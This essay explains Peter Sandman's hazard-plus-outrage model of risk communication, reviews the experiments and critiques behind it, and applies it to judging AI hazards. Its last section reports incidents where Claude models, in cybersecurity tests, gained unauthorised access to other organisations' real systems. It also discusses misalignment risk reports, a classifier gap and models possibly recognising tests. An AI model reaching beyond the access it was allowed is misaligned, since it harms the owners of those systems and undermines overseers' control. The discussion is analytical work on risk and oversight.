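# Peter Sandman's hazard-plus-outrage model and how it applies to warnings about AI

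## Hazard, outrage and the four kinds of risk communication

Risk communication means telling people about dangers and responding to how they feel about them. Peter Sandman, an American consultant in the field, sorts risk communication problems by how dangerous a risk is, which he calls hazard, and how upsetting it is, which he calls outrage. A serious danger that doesn't upset people calls for a warning. When a small danger has made people furious, they need someone to listen to them. When a serious danger has already frightened people, they need help coping with it. Sandman developed the model through work on radon, chemical plants and nuclear power. People who warn about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) also have to consider how great the danger is and how upset their audience already is before they write anything.

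### From campaigners to companies

Sandman came to risk communication through activism. In 1972, soon after finishing a doctorate in communication at Stanford, he started a graduate programme at the University of Michigan for veterans of Earth Day, the environmental demonstrations of 1970, who wanted to learn how to make other people care. He recalls that he soon became an activist himself. His curriculum vitae includes posts as communications coordinator of New Jersey's campaign for a nuclear weapons freeze (1982–1985) and communications counsel to the Environmental Defense Fund (1985–2007).

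Sandman had usually asked how to alert apathetic people, but after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, officials had to steady people who were already frightened. The *Columbia Journalism Review* asked him and a colleague to observe the press coverage, and he then joined the staff of the presidential commission that investigated the accident. Nuclear utilities began to hire him. Some activists disapproved, and he heard that someone had removed his name from a national list of sympathetic academics. By the time of The Sun's short profile *Peter Sandman* (2003), half of his consulting was for the oil, chemical, waste, biotech, nuclear and electric-power industries, though the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and Greenpeace were also clients. He came out of retirement in January 2020 to work on COVID-19, and his website has a lecture on the model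 from February 2025.

Sandman's clients influenced his theory. He wrote its fullest statement, *Responding to Community Outrage* (1993), for officials facing a small hazard and an angry public, and told readers that practically nothing in the book would help them rouse people about a large hazard. The advice for each part of the theory is therefore mostly about lowering outrage, and anyone who wants to raise it has to reverse much of that advice.

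In both kinds of work, it puzzled him that the risks that kill people differ from the risks that upset them. In *Risk = Hazard + Outrage*, Sandman (1998) proposes ranking environmental health risks by how many people they kill each year, then again by how much they alarm the public. He puts the correlation between the two rankings at about 0.2, where 1 would be a perfect match. Smoking, fatty food and driving without a seat belt kill on a large scale but bore people, while toxic waste dumps and pesticide residues bring crowds to public meetings. In 1987, the EPA compared the risks it handled by their effects on health, ecosystems and the economy and by public concern. It too found that technical risk and public concern barely matched, and its own budget followed the concern.

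Sandman thinks most of the usual explanations fail. Many experts blame public ignorance, but he points out that ordinary people cope with probabilities when they want to, as they do in Las Vegas or with a variable-rate mortgage. Companies hope clearer charts will help, but he doubts that any slide show can send 300 angry citizens home content. Environmental activists think the experts are wrong or bought. He grants that the public and a minority of experts were right early about radiation and DDT, but still thinks experts are more likely to be right about the size of a risk. He doesn't blame journalists and campaigners either, because he thinks they can amplify distress but cannot create it.

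### A redefinition of risk

Sandman uses "hazard" for what risk assessors call risk, the probability of a harm multiplied by its magnitude. In an example he gives with invented numbers, solar panels kill 50 people a year, who fall off their roofs while installing or repairing them. A nuclear plant producing the same electricity has a one-in-ten chance, over ten years, of wiping out a town of 5,000. The plant's expected toll is 0.1 × 5,000 = 500 deaths a decade, or 50 a year. Although the two hazards are equal, society would tolerate the panels but never the plant.

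Sandman calls whatever makes that difference "outrage." It includes everything about a risk, apart from its hazard, that people worry about or resent, such as whether they chose it, whether anybody asked them, and whether they trust the people in charge. The word covers fear and concern as well as anger.

He writes the result as Risk = Hazard + Outrage. Nobody can compute that sum, because hazard comes in units such as deaths per year and outrage has no unit on the same scale. For technical readers who dislike the plus sign, he offers R = f(H, O), "a function of hazard and outrage", but never says what the function is. The formula is a proposal to redefine risk. Risk assessors had defined it as probability times magnitude, so anything else that bothered people counted as misperception. Under the new definition, experts and the public each attend to one part of risk and neglect the other.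 He says the experts are usually right about hazard and the public is usually right about outrage.

Sandman means his definition of risk as hazard plus outrage literally. Skiing, according to him, is extraordinarily hazardous but not very risky, because people choose to do it. His evidence is that skiers who have seen the injured come down the mountain still say it isn't that risky. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because skiers may simply think that accidents happen to other skiers. Sandman reports the same optimism among drivers, 85 per cent of whom think they are better than average. If skiers share it, they have misjudged the hazard rather than used "risk" to mean something different. But the definition doesn't depend on this example. Its practical use is to stop managers from treating a complaint about secrecy as a mistake about the size of the hazard.

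The vocabulary has faults, some of which Sandman admits. He uses "hazard" to mean the likelihood and severity of harm, but safety engineers already use it for the source of the harm, such as a cylinder of toxic gas. "Outrage" refers both to what an organisation did to people and to how they feel about it, which don't always occur together. A community may be calm about a risk that is unfair to it because nobody has told it about the risk. The model also provides no way to estimate hazard, so its users have to get that judgement elsewhere. Sandman disclaims any expertise in risk assessment and notes that honest people often disagree about whether an audience needs alarming or reassuring.

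### Twelve components of outrage

Researchers have linked at least 35 variables to outrage. Sandman picks twelve that he thinks dominate most controversies. Each is a scale that runs from calmer to more upsetting. The everyday examples come from his book.

1. Voluntary or coerced: a skiing trip is a holiday, but if strangers strap skis on you and push you down the same slope, it is an assault.
2. Natural or industrial: people will not spend $20 to test for radon, a radioactive gas that rises from the ground, though they would be furious with a company that put it in their basements.
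3. Familiar or exotic: after years of driving without an accident, a car feels safer than the back of an elephant.
4. Not memorable or memorable: people who have lived through a flood take floods more seriously.
5. Not dreaded or dreaded: deaths from cancer cause more concern than the same number of deaths from asthma.
6. Chronic or catastrophic: cars kill more people per mile than aeroplanes do, but aeroplanes kill them in larger groups, and more people fear flying.
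7. Knowable or not knowable: a reporter at Three Mile Island said he would worry much less if radiation were purple.
8. Controlled by me or by others: a cook carving a roast holds the meat close to the blade, and pulls that hand back as soon as somebody else takes the knife.
9. Fair or unfair: the neighbours of a factory live with its dangers while most of the benefits go elsewhere.
10. Morally irrelevant or morally relevant: a parent orders muddy shoes off the dining table even if they are unlikely to damage it.
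11. Trustworthy or untrustworthy sources: patients accept a procedure with known dangers because they trust the doctor who proposes it.
12. Responsive or unresponsive process: hosts forgive a guest who spills a drink and apologises, and resent one who insists that the carpet is fine.

Several of these factors overlap. Voluntariness is about who makes a decision, and control is about who carries it out. If your spouse sends you to the shop, the trip may not be voluntary, but you are still driving. Other factors combine several things. Knowability covers scientific uncertainty, disagreement among experts and whether people can detect the harm. Uncertainty does not always have the same effect. A homeowner uses doubts about radon as a reason to put off testing, but doubts about something a company is doing to the neighbourhood make people more alarmed.

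Sandman doesn't assign weights to the twelve factors. He comes closest when he remarks that people in some studies accept a voluntary risk up to a thousand times more readily than a coerced one. He adds eight lesser factors, including harm to children, harm to future generations, and whether the victim is identifiable. A communicator can use the list to find likely sources of outrage, but not to predict whether an unfair but familiar risk will upset people more than a fair but exotic one.

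### Four situations

For years Sandman taught only two kinds of risk communication, "Watch out" and "Calm down". He saw few challenges where hazard and outrage were both high or both low. On September 11, 2001, the danger was real and the whole country was upset. By his account, he took about a month and a dozen drafts to decide what he had to offer, and when anthrax attacks followed, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, asked for his help. Sandman (2003) expanded the scheme in a column, adding the case where both are high and the easy middle case where both are moderate. *Four Kinds of Risk Communication*, a companion handout (Sandman, 2003), covers the audience, task, medium and barriers for each kind.

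| Situation and present name | Audience | Task | Medium | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High hazard, low outrage: precaution advocacy | Huge, apathetic and inattentive, with few objections | Send brief messages, which for a serious hazard usually means provoking more outrage | Monologue through the mass media | Getting and holding attention |
| Low hazard, high outrage: outrage management | Angry, largely at the communicator; a small committed core, with a larger and calmer group watching | Reduce outrage by listening, acknowledging, apologising and sharing control and credit | Conversation in person, with the audience doing most of the talking | The audience's outrage at the communicator, and the communicator's at the audience |
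| High hazard, high outrage: crisis communication | Huge and very upset, with more fear and misery than anger | Help people bear what they feel, and give them things to do | Mass media, with conversation in person where possible | The stress of the crisis, and treating it as routine publicity |
| Moderate hazard, moderate outrage: the "sweet spot" | Interested, and calm enough to listen | Discuss the issue openly and answer questions | Conversation in person, plus newsletters and websites | Hardly any, though talking to people one at a time is slow |

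In the 2003 column, Sandman called precaution advocacy "public relations", because he saw the essence of public relations as talking to people who are not interested, and he called the middle case "stakeholder relations". He now uses the names in the table. The label "public relations" can mislead a modern reader, because the people he had in mind were health educators, safety trainers and environmental activists. Sandman lists environmental campaigns, radon, employee safety and pandemic preparedness as the sources of his own experience of warning people.

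People in a crisis are upset in a different way from people in a local controversy. Neighbours of an incinerator are angry at the company, whereas people in an epidemic or after an attack are mainly frightened and miserable, and they put aside any anger at the authorities until the crisis is over. Sandman adds that if the feeling becomes unbearable, it may turn into denial. Denial can look identical to apathy from outside, because people do nothing in either case, but people in denial have more concern than they can bear, while apathetic people have hardly any. A louder warning is therefore appropriate only for people who are apathetic.

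When hazard and outrage are both low, there is normally nothing to say. In *Fending Off Outrage*, Sandman (2018) recommends keeping watch, because every assessment of hazard and outrage describes a particular audience at a particular moment. One issue can therefore call for several kinds of communication at once. With bird flu in the mid-2000s, he saw a need to warn people of what might be coming, to calm those who thought it had already arrived, and to prepare for a crisis in case it did arrive.

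Whether hazard and outrage count as "high" or "low" also depends partly on how they compare with each other. In the 2003 column, precaution advocacy applies when the hazard is high "or at least higher than the outrage". A warner who wants to close that gap has to compete for a limited supply of outrage. Most people are apathetic about most risks most of the time, and Sandman (2011), in *The Law of Conservation of Outrage*, argues that outside emergencies communicators mostly reallocate outrage and hardly ever add to the total. If he is right, a campaign that succeeds in worrying people about one danger has probably drawn some of that worry from another.

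### Why upset people think they are in danger

The scheme depends on Sandman's claim that being upset tends to make people think they are in danger, while not being upset tends to make them think they are safe.

This is close to what psychologists call the affect heuristic, in which people judge how risky or beneficial something is by how they feel about it. Paul Slovic, whom Sandman names among the chief influences on his work, coined the term with his colleagues. A person who likes nuclear power tends to rate its benefits high and its dangers low, and a person who dislikes it does the reverse, although a technology can be both useful and dangerous. Relying on the feeling is easier than working out the risks and benefits. The affect heuristic describes how a feeling leads to a judgement, whereas most of the outrage components describe what caused the feeling, which is often something an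 institution did. Sandman also describes a way that outrage can lead to belief without starting from a mental shortcut. Residents who object to an incinerator because the developer kept it secret and ignored their phone calls cannot expect to stop it on those grounds, since law and custom treat hazard as the only proper basis for the decision. So they argue that it threatens their families' health, and eventually they come to believe it.

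Probability neglect means reacting to how bad an outcome would be with little regard to how likely it is. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein introduced the term some years after Sandman described the pattern in his book. If people hear that a sniper has one chance in three of getting them today, they will react to the probability. If the chance is one in 3,000 or one in 300,000, Sandman says, outrage decides whether they take it seriously, even though one risk is a hundred times the other. He thinks people pay more attention to probability than to magnitude when they choose a danger themselves, which is why a likely speeding ticket deters drivers more than an unlikely crash. When somebody else imposes the danger, they look chiefly at the worst case. But people may know that the solar panels and the nuclear plant each kill an average of 50 people a year and still mind more about losing a whole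 town at once. Sandman regards this as a shared value, not an error in arithmetic. It can therefore be hard to tell whether someone who fears a catastrophe has ignored the odds or has understood them and cares more about catastrophes.

Few people dispute that feeling and perceived danger go together, but it is less clear which drives the other. Sandman allows that fear and worry can follow from what people believe about a risk and that they also have an influence of their own. To show that outrage usually comes first, he offers a thought experiment in which a scientist persuades a calm audience that broccoli causes more cancer than dioxin, a notorious industrial pollutant. Asked which of the two the EPA should regulate, the audience, he says, would still choose dioxin. That seems a fair guess, but the listeners have already accepted that the hazard of dioxin is small, so the example shows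 outrage governing what people want done rather than how much danger they think they are in. Sandman needs data to show the latter, and he is frank that he has only two decades of consulting and "a scant handful of empirical research studies".

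## What experiments show about outrage and perceived danger

Sandman repeatedly cites a correlation of about 0.2 between how many people a risk kills and how much it alarms the public. That figure does not come from those studies. In his 1993 book, he gives it for deaths and says the figure for ecosystem damage is about the same. In a 1994 handout, he wrote that the correlations "hover around +.2" for deaths, illness and ecosystem damage. He gives no source in either place. The closest the book comes to data is the EPA's 1987 comparison of risks, along with a 1990 follow-up by the agency's Science Advisory Board. He reports that the correlations in the EPA's comparison were very low, but does not give the values.

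The square of a correlation is the share of variance that one ranking explains in the other, so for a correlation of 0.2 the share is 4 per cent. If the list has 100 hazards, someone who knows nothing about them would do best to guess the middle of the alarm ranking for each one, between 50th and 51st place. If they learn that one hazard kills the most people, they should move their guess for it only to about 41st. Over the whole list, adjustments like that reduce the squared error of the guesses by 4 per cent.

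The 0.2 correlation between how deadly hazards are and how much they alarm people has no dataset behind it, so it is weak evidence. Even if a study of 30 hazards had found exactly 0.2, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.2 to 0.5. The result also depends on which hazards are included. A list of famous controversies would give a low correlation, and adding trivial risks that neither kill nor alarm anyone would raise it. It is safest to conclude only that the correlation is low. Even a low correlation doesn't show that outrage causes the mismatch, because people who were simply wrong about the death rates would produce the same result.

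### Mock news stories in New Jersey

To test whether outrage changes how dangerous something seems, an experimenter has to keep the danger the same and vary the outrage. Sandman, Miller and colleagues tried to do this with invented newspaper stories in *Agency Communication, Community Outrage, and Perception of Risk* (1993). Most earlier researchers had asked people to rate long lists of hazards, which can show that distrust and perceived risk go together, but not which causes which.

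In the first of the three studies, 86 residents of a New Jersey suburb read about barrels of chemicals found in a town and about a planned waste incinerator. The state environmental agency's spokesman was open in one version of each story and grudging in the other. For the barrels story, 42.5 per cent of readers said they would feel angry with the open version and 84.8 per cent with the grudging one. The perceived seriousness of the risk rose only from 4.18 to 4.59 on a six-point scale, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about eight times in a hundred. In the incinerator story, the spokesman's manner made no reliable difference to perceived seriousness.

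The researchers suspected that the two versions were too alike, and that people had looked back at the story to check the facts. In the second study, with 156 residents, they didn't let anyone reread the story and made the contrast much cruder. In one version, the spokesman handed out a list of the chemicals at a friendly meeting. In the other, he refused to name them, telling residents "you probably wouldn't understand them anyway", and the townspeople left angry. Perceived seriousness was 2.65 for the first version and 4.96 for the second.

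The effect is large but hard to interpret. The researchers describe the technical information as identical, but one group read about a list of the chemicals and the other read that their exact composition was still unknown. An official who won't name the chemicals gives people reason to suspect they are worse than he admits. Sandman, Miller and colleagues acknowledge that readers of the angry version may simply not have believed the agency, and they suggest a study in which the facts come from a neutral party.

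Their third study was the largest, with 595 residents, and the contrast between its two stories was more realistic. Both stories described a spill of perchloroethylene, an industrial solvent. In the high-outrage version, the agency neither promised to test nearby wells nor kept the neighbours informed, while in the other it did both. Readers of the high-outrage version averaged 14.18 on an index of perceived risk made from three six-point questions, against 13.42 for the others. The difference is about a quarter of a standard deviation, which means that if you picked one reader at random from each group, the one with the high-outrage story would see more risk roughly 57 times in 100. Those readers were not reliably more willing to spend $500 on having their water tested.

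A separate group read a low-outrage story about a spill that was 100,000 times as bad, based on toxicity, exposure and the number of people exposed. They rated the situation slightly more serious than readers of the low-outrage story about the less severe spill did, but they were no more worried. Extra paragraphs of technical detail had no effect, and readers of the longer stories didn't rate them as more detailed.

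In a handout, Sandman summarises the third study by saying that outrage affected perceived seriousness more than a difference of five orders of magnitude in actual seriousness did. That is true on the three-question index, but the effect of outrage was small and the effect of actual seriousness was too small to detect. The difference between the high- and low-outrage stories accounted for just under 1 per cent of the variation in perceived risk. Everything the researchers measured, including education, sex and a general dislike of pollution, accounted for about 25 per cent. The worse spill may also have had little effect because each person read only one story and so had no milder spill to compare it with.

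### Radiation in Middletown

The next experiment had both a neutral source and something to compare the risk with. In *Communications to Reduce Risk Underestimation and Overestimation*, Sandman and colleagues (1998) analysed questionnaires from 1,402 homeowners in two towns in North and South Carolina. Each had read one of three stories about radiation in the houses of an invented neighbourhood. In the first story, the radiation came from natural radon. In the second, someone had illegally made concrete for the foundations from sand contaminated by nuclear waste, and residents distrusted the state's spokesman. In the third, the sand turned out to contain natural uranium. A trusted university scientist measured the radiation in all three.

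Readers then received a test result for "their" home. Some got only the radiation level and the lifetime chance of lung cancer. Others also got a chart that showed a ladder of radiation levels with the cancer risk at each, the level at which the EPA recommends action, and a red arrow at their own level. The table gives average scores for perceived threat and intention to act. The perceived threat score is the total from four questions about danger, the chance of cancer, concern and fear, and can range from 4 to 23. The intention score is the total from four questions about paying for repairs and moving or buying a house, and can range from 4 to 20.

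| Story | Chance of lung cancer | Threat, number only | Threat, with chart | Action, number only | Action, with chart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radon (low outrage) | 40 in 1,000 | 13.88 | 15.76 | 14.74 | 15.81 |
| Nuclear waste (high outrage) | 1 in 100,000 | 12.57 | 10.45 | 14.72 | 12.64 |
| Natural uranium (low outrage) | 1 in 100,000 | 9.76 | 7.63 | 11.82 | 9.14 |

The nuclear waste and natural uranium stories describe the same chance of cancer, so the 2.8-point gap in perceived threat between them is the effect of outrage. The radon and natural uranium stories are both low in outrage but differ 4,000-fold in hazard, so the 4.1-point gap between them is the effect of hazard. The researchers call the two effects practically equal when people see only the number. That is true for intentions to act, but outrage had about two-thirds as much effect as hazard on perceived threat, and about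 a third as much when people saw the chart.

The chart lowered perceived threat by the same amount, about 2.1 points, in the nuclear waste story as in the natural uranium story. This counts against a rule in Sandman's (1991) handout, *Seven Conclusions about Hazard and Outrage*, that outraged people "don't pay much attention to hazard data". They did pay attention when the data came from someone they trusted, in a form they could read. A plain comparison worked about as well. Some readers of the nuclear waste story were told only that their radiation was 200 times below the normal outdoor level, with no cancer figure, and their average threat score was 10.94. Such comparisons can mislead, though, because some substances are harmful at normal levels and others are harmless at many times the normal level.

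The researchers told other readers of the nuclear waste story that the risk was lower, one in a million, but this made no reliable difference. That looks like probability neglect, but they didn't test the lower number with a calm story, so the result could also mean that people find it hard to tell two tiny risks apart.

The neutral scientist makes it less likely that readers treated official secrecy as evidence about the danger. But the threat score combines a question about the chance of getting cancer with one about how frightened the reader would feel, so it can't show how much outrage changed what people believed.

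Neither experiment shows what outrage adds when the hazard is already high. In two pilot studies for the spill story, students read either a version with high hazard, high outrage and a lot of technical detail or one with low levels of all three, so the effect of outrage can't be separated from the other two. This research therefore doesn't directly support campaigners who hope to make people take a grave danger seriously by making them more upset. Both experiments also asked people to imagine a situation for a few minutes. The researchers expect outrage to matter more in a real controversy that lasts for months, but they say no findings support this.

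### Scales and surveys

Kenneth Lachlan and Patric Spence, two communication researchers, tried to turn hazard and outrage into survey scales that anyone could use. They began with more than 900 Hurricane Katrina evacuees and produced a 13-item questionnaire closely tied to that storm. They then wrote 50 more general items and cut them to 16 over three rounds of testing. People answer on a seven-point scale, and a threat counts as high on hazard or outrage if its average for that factor is above 4, and low if it is below 4 (PR News, *Use the Event Hazard/Outrage Scale as Preparation for Crisis Campaigns*). In *Communicating Risks* (2010), Lachlan and Spence report that the two-part structure fitted the data in one laboratory study, that they could manipulate hazard and outrage in a second, and that the scales were useful in a field study.

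Members of the public fill in both scales, so the hazard score measures how dangerous they think something is, whereas Sandman's four situations depend on how dangerous it actually is. An audience that is apathetic about a deadly risk will score low on both scales, and a communicator who relied on the scores would conclude there was nothing to warn about. The scales are more useful for comparing groups within an audience.

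Later surveys have measured the components of outrage separately. You and Ju (2020), in *The Outrage Effect of Personal Stake, Familiarity, Effects on Children, and Fairness*, asked 592 South Koreans about climate change. Of eleven components, the four in the title were associated with higher perceived risk; trust, control and voluntariness were not. In earlier surveys they review, other components mattered, including distrust and involuntariness for Americans asked about milk containing a growth hormone, and dread and moral wrongdoing for South Koreans asked about fine dust. These correlations don't show that the components caused the worry, but they suggest that no single weighting of them will suit every risk.

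In the newest test, *Affect-inducing cues in risk messages*, Li (2026) counted how many of twelve outrage factors appeared in the opening posts of 228 discussions of a COVID-19 variant on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site. The count didn't predict the share of negative comments among the 12,894 replies. But Li's list left out trust and moral wrongdoing, and distrust was a large part of what the American experiments had varied, so the result is better evidence against counting outrage factors than against the whole idea of outrage.

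### Criticisms of the formula

Sandman calls hazard and outrage "two nearly independent variables", although his own experiments set out to show that outrage makes a hazard look bigger. The two claims are compatible if "hazard" means the technical estimate, since a company's secrecy doesn't make a chemical more toxic. Evidence that hazard also affects outrage is harder to reconcile with independence. In 1993, readers judged the same agency conduct more harshly when the story described a worse spill. In the 1998 experiment, readers of the nuclear waste story scored 3.46 on a five-point question about anger when told only the cancer risk, and 2.75 when told instead how far below normal their radiation was.

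Some of the outrage components are partly about hazard. You and Ju left dread and catastrophic potential out of their survey because anyone who thinks a risk is catastrophic already thinks it is dangerous. In the 1993 spill story, the agency's refusal to test wells is insulting, but it also means that contamination could go unnoticed. Scoring hazard and outrage separately and then adding them therefore counts some things twice.

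The formula also has no common unit for hazard and outrage. The experiments partly address this by measuring the effects of both on the same questionnaire, which gives a kind of exchange rate between them. But in the 1998 study, that rate varied with the question asked and the chart used. The rate also describes only how people react to a risk.

In *Revisiting the Sandman Outrage Model*, Gruetzmacher (2024), an industrial hygienist, proposes multiplying hazard and outrage instead of adding them. Gruetzmacher also renames the result "perceived risk", which brings back the contrast between real and perceived risk that Sandman wanted to get rid of. If hazard and outrage are added, a given amount of outrage raises the total equally for a small hazard and a large one, but if they are multiplied, it raises the total more for the large one. To decide between the two versions, researchers would need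 to vary outrage on its own in stories about both a small hazard and a large one, which neither experiment did.

Adding up the components of outrage is no more reliable. When a reader suggested it, Sandman (2013) objected in *Outrage versus moral panic* that trust, control and responsiveness are far more likely to be major sources of outrage than naturalness or dread. He had written software to weight the components. *Population Distrust of Drinking Water Safety*, which applied the software to a dispute over tap water, reports that it uses 227 questions. Sandman says he kept adjusting the mathematics until the totals matched what had happened in cases he had worked on. That made him willing to bet on the software's predictions for new cases, but matching the cases it was adjusted to fit doesn't show that it can predict others.

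The last criticism is of the word "outrage". When a manager applies it to a resident's complaint that the agency won't test her well, a reasonable request for evidence starts to sound like a mood. Sandman accepts that the word encourages technical people to dismiss the public as merely emotional, but says he couldn't find a better one. In a later handout, *The Nature of Outrage* (1995), he insists that the distinction between hazard and outrage is not one between data and emotions. That answers the criticism of the theory, but a manager who has only an outrage score still won't know what the resident wanted. An apology might calm her, but she would still need the test to know whether her water is safe, so it is better to record the objection itself next to any measure of how upset people are.

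The evidence supports using the model to predict roughly which risks will upset people, but not to calculate how upset they ought to be. In the 1998 study, readers with nuclear waste in their foundations felt 2.8 points more threatened than readers who faced the same chance of cancer from natural uranium. The questionnaire results are consistent with two views of that difference. A risk assessor could call all of it a mistake because only the cancer matters. A resident could reply that somebody had broken the law and put nuclear waste under the house, and that anyone ought to be more upset about that.

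## Judging how great the hazard from advanced AI is

Anyone who says that people are too calm about a danger is claiming that the hazard is greater than their outrage, and Sandman's model helps only with the outrage. For most of the risks he worked on, somebody else could estimate the hazard. Police and coroners count road deaths. Epidemiologists estimated the danger of radon in houses partly from lung cancers among miners who had breathed far more of it. The worst outcome AI campaigners warn about, a catastrophe that kills most or all people, has never happened, so nobody can count its victims or calculate its frequency.

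In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley have no frequencies for events that would kill at least five billion people, so they use near misses, statistical models and trends, such as the growth in computing power used to train AI. Somebody still has to turn this evidence into a probability, and people who have seen the same trends arrive at very different probabilities.

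### Five hazards with different evidence

A warning about "AI" can refer to several dangers, and the evidence for some is much better than for others.

| Hazard | Kind of evidence | What is hard to know |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop advanced AI systems | Near misses, tests of models, arguments about how training shapes them, expert judgement | How close any near miss came to a catastrophe |
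| Misuse for weapons or cyberattacks | Trials of how much models help an attacker, blocked attempts, known attacks | How often capable people will try, and how often they will succeed |
| Job loss | Employment and hiring records for occupations more and less exposed to AI | What would have happened to the same workers without AI |
| Harm to children from chatbots | Individual cases, conversation logs, court filings, surveys | How many of the children would have come to harm anyway |
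| Local effects of data centres | Measurements of noise, air pollution, water use and electricity prices | How much of a regional price rise the data centres caused |

Job loss, harm to children and the effects of data centres resemble the risks Sandman usually dealt with, in that researchers can count something, even if they argue about the cause. A campaign that puts all five hazards in one leaflet encourages readers to apply their confidence about one to another. But a measured rise in electricity bills is not evidence about human extinction, and doubt about extinction is no reason to dismiss a resident kept awake by cooling fans. Each hazard needs its own estimate, and the same audience may be too calm about one and too upset about another.

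The evidence on misuse is mostly about what attackers could do. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints a reply to a critic from Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Amodei mentions "concerning results" in trials of how much the models help with dangerous biology, and says the company has blocked possible attempts to use them for bioweapons. Safeguards against misuse can fail, however. According to a security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous use.

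For cyberattacks, economists can also estimate the damage. *Artificial Intelligence for Risk Analysis and the Risks of AI*, by Bier, Borgonovo and colleagues, introduces a set of papers, including one in which Osman and El-Gendy modelled how AI-driven attacks would spread through world trade and supply chains. Such a model estimates the magnitude of the harm if an attack happens, but Sandman's definition of hazard also includes the probability, which has to come from another source.

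Near misses are the most concrete evidence about loss of control. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. The models were taking cybersecurity tests and had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had connected the tests to the internet. Anthropic found three of the incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. It found the fourth in transcripts the scan had missed, then searched a broader set of about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

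Dividing four by 481 million would not give a meaningful rate. The first stage of the wide search flagged only 9.2 million transcripts for a closer look, so in most of them the model probably had no chance to do anything similar. It is harder still to know what a near miss predicts. Bier and colleagues also describe work by Madsen and others, who used near misses in US Coast Guard records to improve predictions of accidents at sea. Ships do have accidents, so those researchers could check which near misses tended to precede them. Nobody can check how close an AI model that breaks into the wrong computer is to causing a catastrophe.

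### Estimates of catastrophe

The philosopher Toby Ord's widely quoted estimate from 2020 shows how people estimate a probability without past cases to count. He put the chance of human-level AI by 2120 at 50 per cent and the chance of an existential catastrophe if it arrives at 20 per cent, which gives a combined risk of 10 per cent. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith put the chance that it would be possible and affordable by 2070 to build AI that can plan and can outperform people in important domains at 65 per cent. He put the existential risk from such systems by that date at more than 10 per cent.

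Breaking the estimate into steps lets a reader change one of them. Someone who is now almost certain that human-level AI will arrive this century, but keeps Ord's 20 per cent for what happens next, would double Ord's total from 10 to about 20 per cent. The inputs are still guesses. Ord defines an existential catastrophe as one that destroys humanity's long-term potential, and some people could survive it, so his 10 per cent is not a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies.

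Surveys can collect guesses from thousands of people instead of relying on one person's. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 of them, or 15 per cent, took part. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, respondents got different versions of the question about extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", plus a separate one about extremely bad outcomes. The median answer was 5 per cent on every version but one, where it was 10 per cent.

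Critics have said that worried researchers were more likely to reply. AI Impacts paid people to take part and told them only that the topic was the future of AI progress, and about 95 per cent of those who answered any question reached the end. People who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5 per cent. This makes it unlikely that activists produced the result, but it also means that some of the experts who gave the estimates had hardly considered the subject before the survey.

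Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* raises a different objection, that framing the question around extinction skews the answers. Testing several wordings only partly helps, since every version asks about a disaster. When a survey at University College London let researchers answer in their own words, few brought up catastrophe, judging by the headline of Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026). The results are compatible, because a researcher may think first of misinformation when asked what worries her and still put the chance of extinction at 5 per cent when asked about it directly.

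AI Impacts calls the forecasts "rough estimates" and sees little reason to think they are highly reliable. They are better evidence of many researchers' doubts about AI's safety than of a one-in-twenty chance of disaster. They also date from 2023, before the incidents at Anthropic and several generations of models.

More recent assessments look at particular models over a much shorter period. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, rates the risk of catastrophe from misalignment, meaning models that act on aims their developers did not intend, as low, up from "very low" previously. The company supports this rating with three linked claims: the models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they hide, severe and pervasive misalignment that the company doesn't know about is "very unlikely", and the company is likely to catch much of the harm from the rest. Readers can disagree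 widely about what probability "very unlikely" stands for, so these claims don't provide a figure for expected deaths. Anthropic also lists reasons the claims might fail, including that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and they gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called Anthropic's case "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed publication, though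 it redacted nothing.

If the risk is low because the models' abilities are limited, the estimate goes out of date when more capable models arrive. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), from November, agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. METR had more access when it assessed whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, and that what they saw often had several plausible interpretations.

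A rating of "low" for the models of July 2026 doesn't contradict Ord's estimate of 10 per cent for the century, because the two cover different periods. A campaigner who quotes only Ord, or a company that quotes only the rating, answers one question as if that settled the other. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, calls the science of loss-of-control risk "nascent" and thinks it is hard to put a confident limit on the danger even for the next few months.

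### Whether the hazard is high at all

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) question the steps that lead to large probabilities, but don't offer a smaller one of their own. Many forecasts of explosive progress assume that AI will automate AI research, so that each system helps to build a better one, and that nothing in society can slow the result. Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think how quickly people and organisations change will set the pace. They also see a growing gap between tasks with easily checked answers, where AI has made rapid progress, and open-ended work. When they had leading AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers rejected the papers. They plan to repeat the test with newer models, and a different result would weaken this part of their case.

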